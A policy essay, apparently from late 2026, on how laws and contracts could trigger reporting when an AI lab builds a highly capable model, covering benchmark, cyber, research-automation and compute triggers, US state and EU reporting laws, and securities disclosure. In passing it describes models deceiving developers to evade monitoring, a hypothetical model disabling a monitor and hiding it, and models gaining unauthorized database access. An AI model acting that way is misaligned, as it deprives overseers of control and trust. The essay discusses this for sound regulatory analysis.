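Benchmarks also become obsolete quickly. Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that those two models scored 0.43 percent and 0.18 percent. A lawyer drafting a contract then might well have thought a threshold of 50 percent was years away. Astra passed it in September on either harness. Stanford HAI (2026) likewise found in its annual survey of AI that models take only months to master tests that researchers had designed to last for years.

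### A dangerous-capability threshold

Labs already use thresholds for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI sets its own in its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), preliminary evidence on 7 August, 27 days before the release, suggested that Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities, and the company then required staff to run the model only in higher-security research environments.

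A duty based on this threshold would have given a recipient almost four weeks' notice if preliminary evidence had been enough to trigger it. Preliminary evidence should be enough, because a lab could otherwise take as long as it liked to reach a final classification. Locking down a model shows that the lab considers the evidence serious, and it leaves traces that an outsider could check. In the week after OpenAI imposed the restrictions, the computing it allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analyzed fell by 59.2 percent.

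Over the same week, computing for other classes of model rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall. OpenAI attributes this to researchers finding other uses for idle chips, and there is no reason to think it was trying to escape a rule. But a lab under a legal duty could deliberately stop work on a model that is about to cross the threshold and continue with a similar one. The duty should therefore cover all of a lab's models, including unfinished ones.

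The threshold is too narrow to serve as a sign of AGI. A specialized hacking model would cross it even if it were useless at everything else, while a very general model might never cross it, particularly if the lab had kept dangerous material out of its training. The lab also picks the tests, decides how hard to push the model during them, and writes the framework, so it can raise a threshold it expects to cross. Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal has the same weakness because it relies on each lab's own safety plan.

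### How much of the research the AI does

Another approach is to measure how much of a lab's own research its AI performs. This may be the most important ability to know about, since a model that can improve AI could soon produce a much more capable one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from within the labs. OpenAI and Anthropic both published such evidence in September 2026, and each chose its own definition and took its own measurements.

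OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman had set the deadline in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

Much of the evidence concerns how heavily OpenAI's researchers use agents. By mid-August, the research organization's agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Before June, they had put in less total time than people. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges developers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. As eWeek says, the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Two agents that each spend eight hours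 failing to fix a bug add two workdays to the total.

Success rates are more useful for a trigger. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents completed the tasks researchers gave them, and OpenAI reports that success generally rose between January and July. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and those tasks are much shorter than the few-day tasks in OpenAI's definition. The definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on human help, so an outsider could not show that OpenAI met the goal in September rather than June, or that OpenAI had not met it at all.

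OpenAI is fairly open about these limits. It calls its measurements preliminary, expects research as a whole to speed up less than the individual figures suggest, and says that people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Very little of what the agents write is high-level planning. The problem is worse for the company's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reported that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, intend to "define what that means" when the time comes. If OpenAI writes the definition after building the system, it can choose when to say it has met the target.

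Anthropic's measure is closer to something a law could use because it has a six-level scale, devised by the research institute Epoch AI. At AL0, people do the work without AI. At AL3, AI can do large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and at AL5 no person is involved. Anthropic found that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February (Raj, in *AI is now building AI*). More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above. None of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

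Anthropic built the index from internal records that included Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An outsider would need those records to repeat the calculation. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. If a model overrates its own contribution, the index will be too high, and the error may grow as models do more of the work.

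A lab could also change the figure without changing what its AI can do. Suppose it counts 100 research tasks and AI leads 26 of them. If the lab adds 50 easy tasks and gives them all to agents, AI leads 76 of 150, or 51 percent. To lower the figure, the lab could have a person approve each step and class the work as AL3. Distinguishing "close direction" from "supervision" takes judgment, and a lab facing a duty at 50 percent would have a strong incentive to choose the label that keeps the figure low.

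The trigger is also hard to date. Suppose the threshold were 10 percent. If the share grew by the same amount each month, from 1 percent in mid-February to 26 percent in mid-August, it crossed the threshold in late April. If it grew by a constant proportion each month, it crossed in late June. A lab that measures only twice a year could honestly not know which date is right, so the duty would have to require monthly figures.

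METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier attempt, a February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic relied partly on a survey about model use. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. The newer index at least measures partial automation. METR's second point also counts against setting a reporting threshold at AL5, since the lab might by then have had months of much faster progress.

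Even a perfect measure of research automation would not measure AGI. A model might lead most of a lab's coding and experiments but be a poor lawyer or teacher, and so not meet OpenAI's definition. A lab could also build a very general model and keep it away from research out of caution.

### Training compute

Compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model, is the easiest of these quantities to measure, and some AI laws already use it to decide which developers they cover. Brockman described Astra as OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculation. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports a similar figure from Huang.

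Total compute is the number of chips, multiplied by the useful operations each performs per second, multiplied by the length of the run in seconds. If 100,000 chips each managed 10^15 useful operations a second (an invented round figure), a 90-day run would use about 8 × 10^26 operations and a 30-day run about a third of that. A duty should therefore use total operations rather than a chip count, and a regulator could check the total against the computing supplier's records. For the hypothetical lab, that supplier is the partner. Because the partner bills the lab for computing, the lab would find it hard to hide a large run from it.

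Compute also gives the earliest warning, since a lab knows its plans before training begins. But a large run doesn't always produce a more capable model. Astra's huge run produced no improvement on the Artificial Analysis index in use at its launch. A lab could also avoid a compute limit by splitting the work into several runs or by training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. It might even cross an important capability threshold without any training, as the Strands result for Opus 5 suggests. A compute trigger works best as notice that a lab is about to attempt a large training run, with a second trigger for reporting the results.

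### Whether Astra would have counted

The table applies an example of each trigger to Astra. OpenAI had none of these duties. The cut-offs are illustrative, except for OpenAI's cyber threshold.

| Trigger | Did Astra meet it? | Likely false alarm | Likely miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal definition of AGI | Disputed: Huang thought so, ARC Prize made no such claim | An executive with something to sell declares AGI early | Nobody with authority makes a declaration |
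| 90 percent on ARC-AGI-3 | Yes with the adapter, no with the standard harness | A model excels at puzzle games and little else | The lab tests with a weak harness |
| OpenAI's "critical" cyber level | Yes from 7 August, if preliminary evidence counts | A narrow hacking model | A general model with weak hacking skills |
| AI leads half of the lab's research | Unknown: OpenAI published no comparable share | Agents take on many more easy tasks | A person nominally directs each step |
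| Training run on 100,000 GPUs | Yes, before training finished | A large run disappoints | An efficient small model, or better tools |

Depending on the trigger, OpenAI would have had to report Astra during training, in August, around its September launch, or never. A lab can also know that its model has passed a threshold, such as 90 percent on ARC-AGI-3, before outsiders do. OpenAI sent journalists a draft of the launch post under embargo that included a score of 98.6 percent before ARC Prize published its results.

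The argument over Astra may also have been about the wrong model. Within days of Huang's and Brockman's statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI said that an internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof. The Society noted that the proof still needed independent scrutiny. Whether or not the proof holds up, OpenAI was saying that its best model was not available to the public, and a duty tied to released models would not have covered that model.

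### Dropping the word AGI

Since each trigger fails in its own way, an alternative is to replace the AGI trigger with a list of thresholds, any one of which would require a report. Nobody would have to settle what AGI means. A lab could game one measure fairly easily, but staying under limits on compute, hacking ability and research automation at the same time would be much harder. The idea also fits OpenAI's view of AGI as one point in a series, and the company says labs should be required to publicly track their progress toward self-improving AI.

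Triggering the duty when a model crosses any one of several thresholds causes more false alarms but fewer misses than using a single threshold. Suppose there are five thresholds, and an unremarkable model has a 10 percent chance of crossing each. If the errors are independent, the chance that it crosses at least one is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent. If each threshold alone would miss an important model 40 percent of the time, all five would miss it only 0.4^5, or about 1 percent, of the time. The real miss rate would be higher because the errors are not independent. The same lab runs most of the tests, and if it uses a weak harness or makes little effort, several results will be too low together.

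Whether 41 percent is tolerable depends on what happens after a report. A false alarm wastes a few days if the report leads to a confidential conversation with a regulator, but if every report becomes a public announcement, people will soon stop reading them. When a model crosses a threshold on the list, the lab should therefore report only which threshold it crossed, with what harness and by how much, and let the recipient decide whether the news is important. This would have worked reasonably well for Astra, because a report that it scored 99.9 percent with the adapter and 62.7 percent without is much more informative than an announcement that AGI has arrived.

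The any-one rule should not apply to payments. If the hypothetical lab could collect its $35 billion by crossing any of five thresholds, it would aim for the easiest. The partner would sensibly insist on a single demanding test or on several together. The contract's milestone and the public reporting threshold should therefore be separate, even when they concern the same model.

The public would not learn from a list of thresholds whether a lab has AGI, and some people will feel that using one avoids the question. This seems a small loss, because Ball and Kokotajlo wanted the public to hear about novel and major capabilities, which a list can capture. A report that used the word AGI would also restart the argument about definitions.

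Keeping the list current is a more serious difficulty. After Astra, almost every leading model with a good harness would meet a 90 percent threshold on ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize is now exploring how to test self-improvement and open-ended innovation. Someone has to retire old thresholds and add new ones, perhaps every few months, which is faster than legislatures usually work. The lab cannot do this, because it could retire a threshold shortly before its next model was due to cross it.

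## What reporting laws already require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that makes frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, report certain dangers. The EU's AI Act covers the same companies when they sell in Europe. The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December 2026, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

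The state laws are very similar because New York and Illinois borrowed most of California's wording. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws apply to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

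The hypothetical lab easily exceeds both limits. With 100,000 chips each performing 10^15 useful operations a second, a training run passes 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency; incidents also go to the attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
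| Serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Risk from internal use | Every three months, or on the lab's own reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | No separate periodic report |
| New model | Public report by release | Public report by release | Public report by release | Notice within two weeks of meeting the systemic-risk condition |
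| Do unreleased models count? | Yes, for incidents and internal use | Yes, if the model has a link to New York | Yes, for incidents and internal use | Yes, if the lab means to sell the model in the EU |

The start date for incident reporting in Illinois is slightly uncertain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the law's core duties, including incident reports, as "beginning January 1, 2028". But the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* attaches that date only to the safety framework and the yearly independent audit. The trade publication The Paypers reports that the law takes effect at the start of 2027, so a cautious lab would be ready to report incidents by then.

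### California's reports on internal use

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contains the most relevant duty for an unreleased model. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing.

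"Catastrophic risk" here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in share value does not count as damage.

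The duty covers "any assessment", so a lab that has made no assessment has nothing to summarize. Another part of SB 53 partly fixes this by requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess risks from internal use. But each lab writes its own framework, including the capability thresholds and the point at which in-house use becomes extensive enough to need a review. A lab that promised a review before any extensive use would have something to report fairly soon, while one that promised a yearly review might have nothing to send in most quarters.

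Very few people would read the summary, because the office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know and the state's public-records law does not apply. The office's annual public report covers only incidents. SB 53 expressly lets the office forward incident reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but it gives no such permission for internal-use summaries. It is therefore unclear whether an official who read an alarming summary could send it to the federal government.

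The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) improves on this by requiring the state office to agree to any schedule other than a quarterly one and by allowing it to forward internal-use summaries to other government bodies. However, the confidentiality provision seems to contain a mistake. It exempts reports on internal use "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one" from public-records requests, but the duty to send those reports is in section 1422. A court would probably apply the exemption anyway, since the intention is fairly obvious.

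### Fifteen days or 72 hours

The three states define a critical safety incident in the same way. Most of the definition requires actual harm. It covers unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or their theft or alteration, if this kills or injures someone. It also covers loss of control that kills or injures someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. Even without actual harm, a lab must report a model that deceives it to get around the lab's controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

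California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it. New York gives 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois also allows 72 hours from reasonable belief. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

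When a reporting period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. Suppose that at 9 a.m. on 10 April, engineers at the hypothetical lab find logs that convincingly show the new model switched off a monitor and hid the fact. The lab should report this to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on 13 April. In California, it might argue that it had not discovered an incident until its investigation ended on 24 April, which would give it until 9 May to report.

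Many serious events fall outside the definition. If a foreign government stole the weights and nobody was hurt, the lab would not have to report the theft as an incident. If a model broke into another company's database and caused $5 million in damage, the lab would probably have to report it only if the model had also deceived the lab in the way described above. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Ziosi, Scott Singer and eleven others, notes that models have already gained unauthorized access to external databases.

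An incident report doesn't need to contain much. The state forms have fields for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use, but none for what else the model can do. The reports are exempt from public-records requests. The public gets only anonymized, aggregated information once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. There are so few large labs that readers may be able to guess which one had the incident.

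### Notifying the European Commission

Of these laws, the EU's notification duty comes closest to requiring a capability report. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider must notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will.

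If the hypothetical lab began a 90-day run on its 100,000 chips on 1 November, the run would pass 10^25 operations on its second day, and the notice would be due by 16 November at the latest. It could be due well before then, because the lab would have known the run's size before starting. Either way, the Commission would receive the notice more than three months before the model passed its threshold on 1 March.

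But the Commission would learn only that a large model was coming. The definition of high-impact capabilities is relative, so every leading model meets it, whether or not it is close to AGI. The lab would not have to send a second notice if the model passed a far more demanding test in March. It could also argue in its notice that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. The criteria include how many tasks the model can do without more training, how well it learns new ones and how autonomously it works, which comes close to describing AGI. The Commission must publish a current list of the models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. No other recipient covered here has a duty to publish the names of particular models.

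The EU AI Act largely exempts research and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. A lab that intended to keep a model in-house permanently would therefore have a good argument that it owed no notice, at least if it did not use the model to serve customers in the EU.

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act also requires labs to report incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* found that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI also has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks this may be partly because the scope of the duty is legally uncertain. It recommends interpreting the duty more broadly and strengthening incentives to report voluntarily. Two cases are too few to establish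 a pattern, but they suggest that labs can stay silent when it is unclear which incidents they must report.

The EU's voluntary code of practice is more precise. Signatories agree to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days, a serious cybersecurity breach within 5, a death within 10 and other serious harm within 15. The theft of a model's weights counts as a breach even if nobody is hurt, a case the American definition leaves out. Signatories also agree to give the AI Office a safety report on each new model by the time it goes on the market.

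### The hypothetical lab's six months

Suppose the lab's new model passes the threshold in its contract on 1 March 2027, and nobody is hurt. All of these laws apply by then, except for Illinois's framework and audit requirements.

On that day the lab owes these governments nothing. Under terms like Amazon's, it would have to notify its partner by Wednesday 3 March.

If the lab sends its internal-use summaries at the end of each calendar quarter, the states might receive one on 31 March. It would cover the new model only if the lab had already assessed the risk of using the model in-house. If the lab finished that assessment on 2 April, it could wait until 30 June to send the summary, almost four months after the test. The summary would cover dangers such as hacking and weapons, but the lab wouldn't have to mention that the model had passed a milestone worth $35 billion. The states could not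 be expected to publish the summary.

Even then, New York might not receive a report. The bill text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* limits the law to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. If the lab trained the model in Texas and only its California staff used it, New York could not require a report until the model reached the state in September.

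The public would not get a document until 1 September. All three states require a transparency report before or at release. The report must include the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved. The report doesn't have to include benchmark scores or the date the lab first had the model.

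In the meantime, the lab must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It could not, for example, publicly describe the new model as harmless if its own tests showed otherwise. It could probably still let customers believe that the product on sale was its best model, because that is not a statement about catastrophic risk.

### What the partner owes

The state laws place reporting duties on whoever trains, or has started to train, a frontier model. None imposes a duty on a company merely because it invests in a lab, supplies its computing power or resells its models. A partner that trains its own models with more than 10^26 operations must report on those models, but not on the lab's.

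New York and Illinois require large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state, and a privately held lab must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. The hypothetical partner, with 27 percent, would be on the list. If the lab went public, the threshold would rise to 50 percent and the partner would drop off. The list also wouldn't include anything about the milestone payment, since the partner was already on it. According to The Paypers, New York has opened a portal where companies including OpenAI and Anthropic must register by 1 January 2027.

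Hosting the model would probably not make the partner responsible for reporting either, because storing weights is not training. The lab also would not "deploy" the model by putting it on the partner's servers, as long as the partner could not use it.

Giving the partner early access could bring the public transparency report forward by three months, which neither company would want. In all three states, deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. If the lab let its partner start building products on the new model on 1 June, the report would arguably be due that day instead of 1 September. The lab would reply that the partner was only helping to develop or evaluate the model, and the laws exempt access with that "primary purpose". That defense would be weaker for a reseller preparing products than for one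 running tests.

Whether a partner that modifies the model counts as a developer itself depends on small differences in the laws' wording. California and New York count a company as a frontier developer only if "the person has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations of computing power. A partner that spent 10^24 operations fine-tuning the lab's model would fall far short. Illinois left those words out, so someone could argue that the partner had trained a frontier model because the total, including the lab's original run, exceeds the limit. That reading seems a stretch, but the text does not rule it out. In the EU, Commission guidelines from 2025 generally treat a company that modifies a model as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

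A partner can still acquire duties by contract. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advises businesses that use frontier models to review their agreements with developers for new safety and reporting obligations. A reseller might, for example, have to report an incident to the lab quickly enough for the lab to meet a 72-hour deadline. Such a term would help the lab comply, but it would not give a regulator any claim against the partner.

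### The federal rule of 2023

The federal government briefly had a broader reporting requirement. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require companies that trained very large models to report their training plans, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the 10^26 threshold in the state law mirrors the one in that order.

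The order would also have covered some commercial partners, because companies with very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power, whether or not they trained models themselves.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished it. Because the duty rested on an executive order, a new president could end it without Congress. OpenAI and Microsoft could similarly delete their AGI clause without anyone else's approval.

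### Danger and capability

A report on a model's dangers, like OpenAI's cyber threshold, can fail to show that the model is very general. If the hypothetical lab's model could do the work of most lawyers, accountants and engineers but knew little about weapons and worked under close supervision, the lab could honestly report a low catastrophic risk.

In practice, dangerous capabilities and general ability overlap. A very general model would probably be good at hacking, so a report on its dangers would often reveal that something important had happened. OpenAI's finding in August 2026 that Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities, for example, would probably belong in a quarterly summary to California. But the state would learn about Astra's hacking ability, and not necessarily about its score on ARC-AGI-3 or how much of OpenAI's research its agents were doing.

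The legislators seem to have had capabilities in mind. They wrote in the findings of SB 53 that incident reports would help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public, and New York's bill has almost the same sentence. But incident reports are a poor way to warn the government about such capabilities, because they usually arrive after something has gone wrong. A capability can exist for months without causing an incident, and a warning would be most useful during that time.

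The laws' biggest omission is AI that does AI research. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) proposes a framework in which developers would file confidential disclosures on research automation with the government every quarter and whenever there was a material change. The government would publish an aggregate report once a year. If a new model suddenly took over half of the hypothetical lab's research, the lab would have to report the change even if it considered the model safe, which no existing law requires.

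Supporters of SB 53 accept that it is incomplete. In their Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues call it a critical first step that will produce evidence for later policy. They also think California must get enough information about serious incidents and prepare for recursive self-improvement. They know the law well but are not entirely detached from it, since one now works at the California office that receives the reports and another works at Anthropic. Their case for gathering evidence is convincing, but evidence kept confidential can inform only the few officials allowed to read it.

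Some critics worry more about the variety of state rules. At the panel that Keith covered, Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, warned that states could define AI products differently and leave companies unsure what applied to them. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied in effect that states need room to test different approaches while Congress does nothing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that disagreements over definitions and scope can look small but have often blocked legislation. Three states that copied much of the same text still set different deadlines, counted from different starting points. They would probably find it much harder to agree on a definition of AGI.

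New York may be able to narrow the gap without a new law. The New York State Senate's *Section 1429 Rulemaking authority* (2026) lets the state office consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that promote safety and transparency. A rule requiring labs to report when a model crosses any of several listed thresholds could plausibly qualify, and the office could update the list faster than a legislature could. Labs would probably object that the Act is about catastrophic risk, not general ability. SB 53 gives California's office no similar power. Each year the state's Department of Technology reviews only the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers, and it can only recommend changes. A New York rule would also miss any model that nobody in the state develops, runs or buys.

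## What investors must be told

US securities law covers many facts that the state AI laws leave out. A model that could do most office work without endangering anyone might never appear in a report to California, but it would matter a lot to anyone buying or selling the lab's shares. The lab, its partner or both could have to tell investors about it, depending on which of them has public shareholders and what they have already said.

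These rules now apply in full to some frontier developers. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had listed in June. OpenAI is still private. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh implies that OpenAI gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a confidential draft by June (Parekh (2026), in *AI*), but the company appears to have filed nothing publicly. On 1 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that OpenAI was expected to list in the first half of 2027.

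### Whether the news is material

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Supreme Court applied this test to uncertain events in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, an industrial company, had falsely denied three times that it was discussing a merger. Shareholders who sold before the merger, at a lower price, sued. The Court held that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on its probability and its magnitude, and rejected Basic's argument that talks were immaterial until the two sides had agreed on a price and structure.

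Suppose the hypothetical lab is worth $1 trillion and its partner is worth $3 trillion. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) gave a similar value for Anthropic, $1.02 trillion, at the top of an early price range. If the new model does as well in ordinary use as it did in the test on 1 March, the lab's value will rise by $300 billion. The table shows that gain multiplied by the chance that it happens.

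| Chance that the model does as well in use | Expected gain for the lab | Share of the lab's value | Partner's 27 percent of the gain | Share of the partner's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $15 billion | 1.5 percent | $4 billion | 0.1 percent |
| 40 percent | $120 billion | 12 percent | $32 billion | 1.1 percent |
| 90 percent | $270 billion | 27 percent | $73 billion | 2.4 percent |

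The Court set no cut-off, so arithmetic alone cannot settle whether the result is material. But a lab that gave its model a 40 percent chance of being AGI would struggle to argue that the result was immaterial. The partner has a better argument, but it could still fail, because the SEC's staff warned companies in 1999 against assuming that anything under 5 percent is immaterial, and the partner also has to find $35 billion within days.

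The lab could not avoid disclosure by saying that its test scores are noisy. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the maker of a cold remedy argued that reports of users losing their sense of smell were immaterial because there were too few to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court refused to make statistical significance a requirement for materiality.

Labs have also given investors reasons to care about new models. In *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, Wang and Soni (2026) reported that Anthropic attributes customer usage, and therefore revenue, to new models, according to a draft prospectus Reuters read in September. A company that has told investors this would struggle to claim later that its best model yet did not matter to them.

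### Why a material fact can stay secret

American companies have no general duty to disclose every material fact. The Supreme Court wrote in *Basic* that "silence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading". The hypothetical lab's position closely resembles that of Texas Gulf Sulphur, which drilled into an extraordinarily rich body of ore in Ontario in November 1963 and kept quiet for five months while it bought the surrounding land. A federal appeals court accepted in 1968 that the timing of an announcement was largely a matter of business judgment, but it punished the insiders who had bought shares in the meantime. The hypothetical lab could likewise give business reasons for waiting until September.

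Companies have to disclose information to investors only when a particular rule requires it. Listed companies must report certain events on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. These include signing or ending a major contract outside the ordinary course of business, going bankrupt, and losing a chief executive, but not making a technical breakthrough.

Since 2023, however, the list has included material cybersecurity incidents. If thieves took the weights of a listed lab's best model, the lab would probably have to tell the public within four business days of deciding that the theft was material. Under the state AI laws, the theft would count as an incident only if someone was hurt. The Attorney General can delay the SEC disclosure to protect national security or public safety. A rule for capability thresholds could copy this SEC rule, which already requires fast disclosure of a technical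 event and makes an exception for secrets.

Listed companies must also discuss known trends that are reasonably likely to materially affect revenue or income. If the lab expected the model to lift sales sharply in the autumn, this duty would probably apply to its quarterly report. The lab could perhaps comply by saying that it expected strong demand for new products, without mentioning the test.

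Nasdaq's rules come closest to a general duty to disclose. Except in unusual circumstances, a listed company must promptly disclose material information that could affect the value of its shares. But it may withhold news that it can keep confidential if disclosure would harm its legitimate plans, and a listed lab preparing a product launch would almost certainly claim that exception. Courts have also generally not let investors sue over breaches of exchange rules.

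### Silence and half-truths

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court reduced companies' legal risk for staying silent. Macquarie owned storage tanks that held a high-sulfur fuel oil, and investors complained that it had not discussed an international rule that would sharply limit the fuel's use. The Court held unanimously that investors cannot sue for a pure omission under Rule 10b-5(b), the main ban on misleading statements, even if SEC rules required the missing information. Investors must identify a statement that the omission made misleading.

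The SEC can still bring its own case over an incomplete report. Investors also have stronger rights when a company first sells shares to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, they can sue the company over a required fact that is missing from its registration statement, without proving that it meant to deceive them. A lab that went public between March and September would therefore run a much greater risk by staying silent than one that went public the year before.

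For a lab that is already listed, what it says in the meantime matters most. It could decline to discuss unreleased models, but it would be making a false statement if it told investors that its current product was the most capable model it had built when it had already built a better one. A less clear case is a warning that something "may" happen when it already has. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, on roughly this basis, after they alleged that it had left its risk warnings unchanged despite finding a privacy bug in its Google+ social network. A lab could face a similar claim if it kept warning that it might someday build a model able to replace most office workers after it had built one.

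Rule 10b-5 covers private companies too, because it applies to the sale of any security. OpenAI is trying to raise up to $20 billion, according to EconoTimes, and the rule bars it from misleading buyers. But labs don't have to publish what they tell private investors, and a buyer who later learns that the lab had a better model than it disclosed has usually paid less than the security was worth.

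### Telling the partner and nobody else

Regulation FD, which the SEC adopted in 2000, bars listed companies from giving material news to favored investors before everyone else, unless those investors have expressly agreed to keep it confidential. If the hypothetical partner, a 27 percent shareholder, had signed a nondisclosure agreement, as Amazon did with OpenAI, a listed lab could notify it by 3 March and wait until September to tell other investors.

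Insider-trading law then generally requires people who know the news to disclose it or abstain from trading. The partner could still buy $35 billion of new shares directly from the lab, because both sides of that sale know about the model. It could not buy more from an uninformed shareholder on the open market. It might also have to suspend purchases of its own stock if the news were material to that stock's value.

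The ban may also cover shares in other companies. In 2024 a federal jury in California found Matthew Panuwat liable for insider trading. While working at the drug company Medivation, he had learned that Pfizer was about to buy it, and he bought options on a different drug company whose shares he expected to rise on the news. By the same reasoning, a researcher who saw the test result on 1 March and bought shares in a chipmaker might be breaking the law.

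These limits put some pressure on a lab to announce. Employees who know about the model may be unable to sell shares for six months, except under trading plans they set up beforehand, and many will be relying on those sales to pay for houses. The lab could relieve the pressure by announcing early. It could also tell fewer employees about the model, so that the others stay free to trade, but then fewer people would be able to notice if it misled a regulator.

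### Amazon's redacted milestone

The agreement behind Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI shows how much a listed partner can withhold even when it files the contract. The published agreement has two triggers for the remaining $35 billion. A "Mandatory Funding Event" would oblige Amazon to pay within five business days. GeekWire found in the filings that an OpenAI listing would also oblige Amazon to buy the remaining shares, by the later of four weeks after notice of a confidential filing or five business days after a public one. The commitment was to expire on 31 December 2028, or earlier if a separate collaboration agreement, which neither company has published, ended.

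Amazon redacted the definition of the funding event, the events that could end the commitment, the meaning of a material breach and the conditions for the later purchase. Item 601 of the SEC's Regulation S-K allows a company to redact a term in a contract it files if the term is not material and is of a type the company treats as private or confidential. The company must mark each redaction. Since 2019 it has not needed the SEC's permission in advance, though SEC staff can ask to see the full version.

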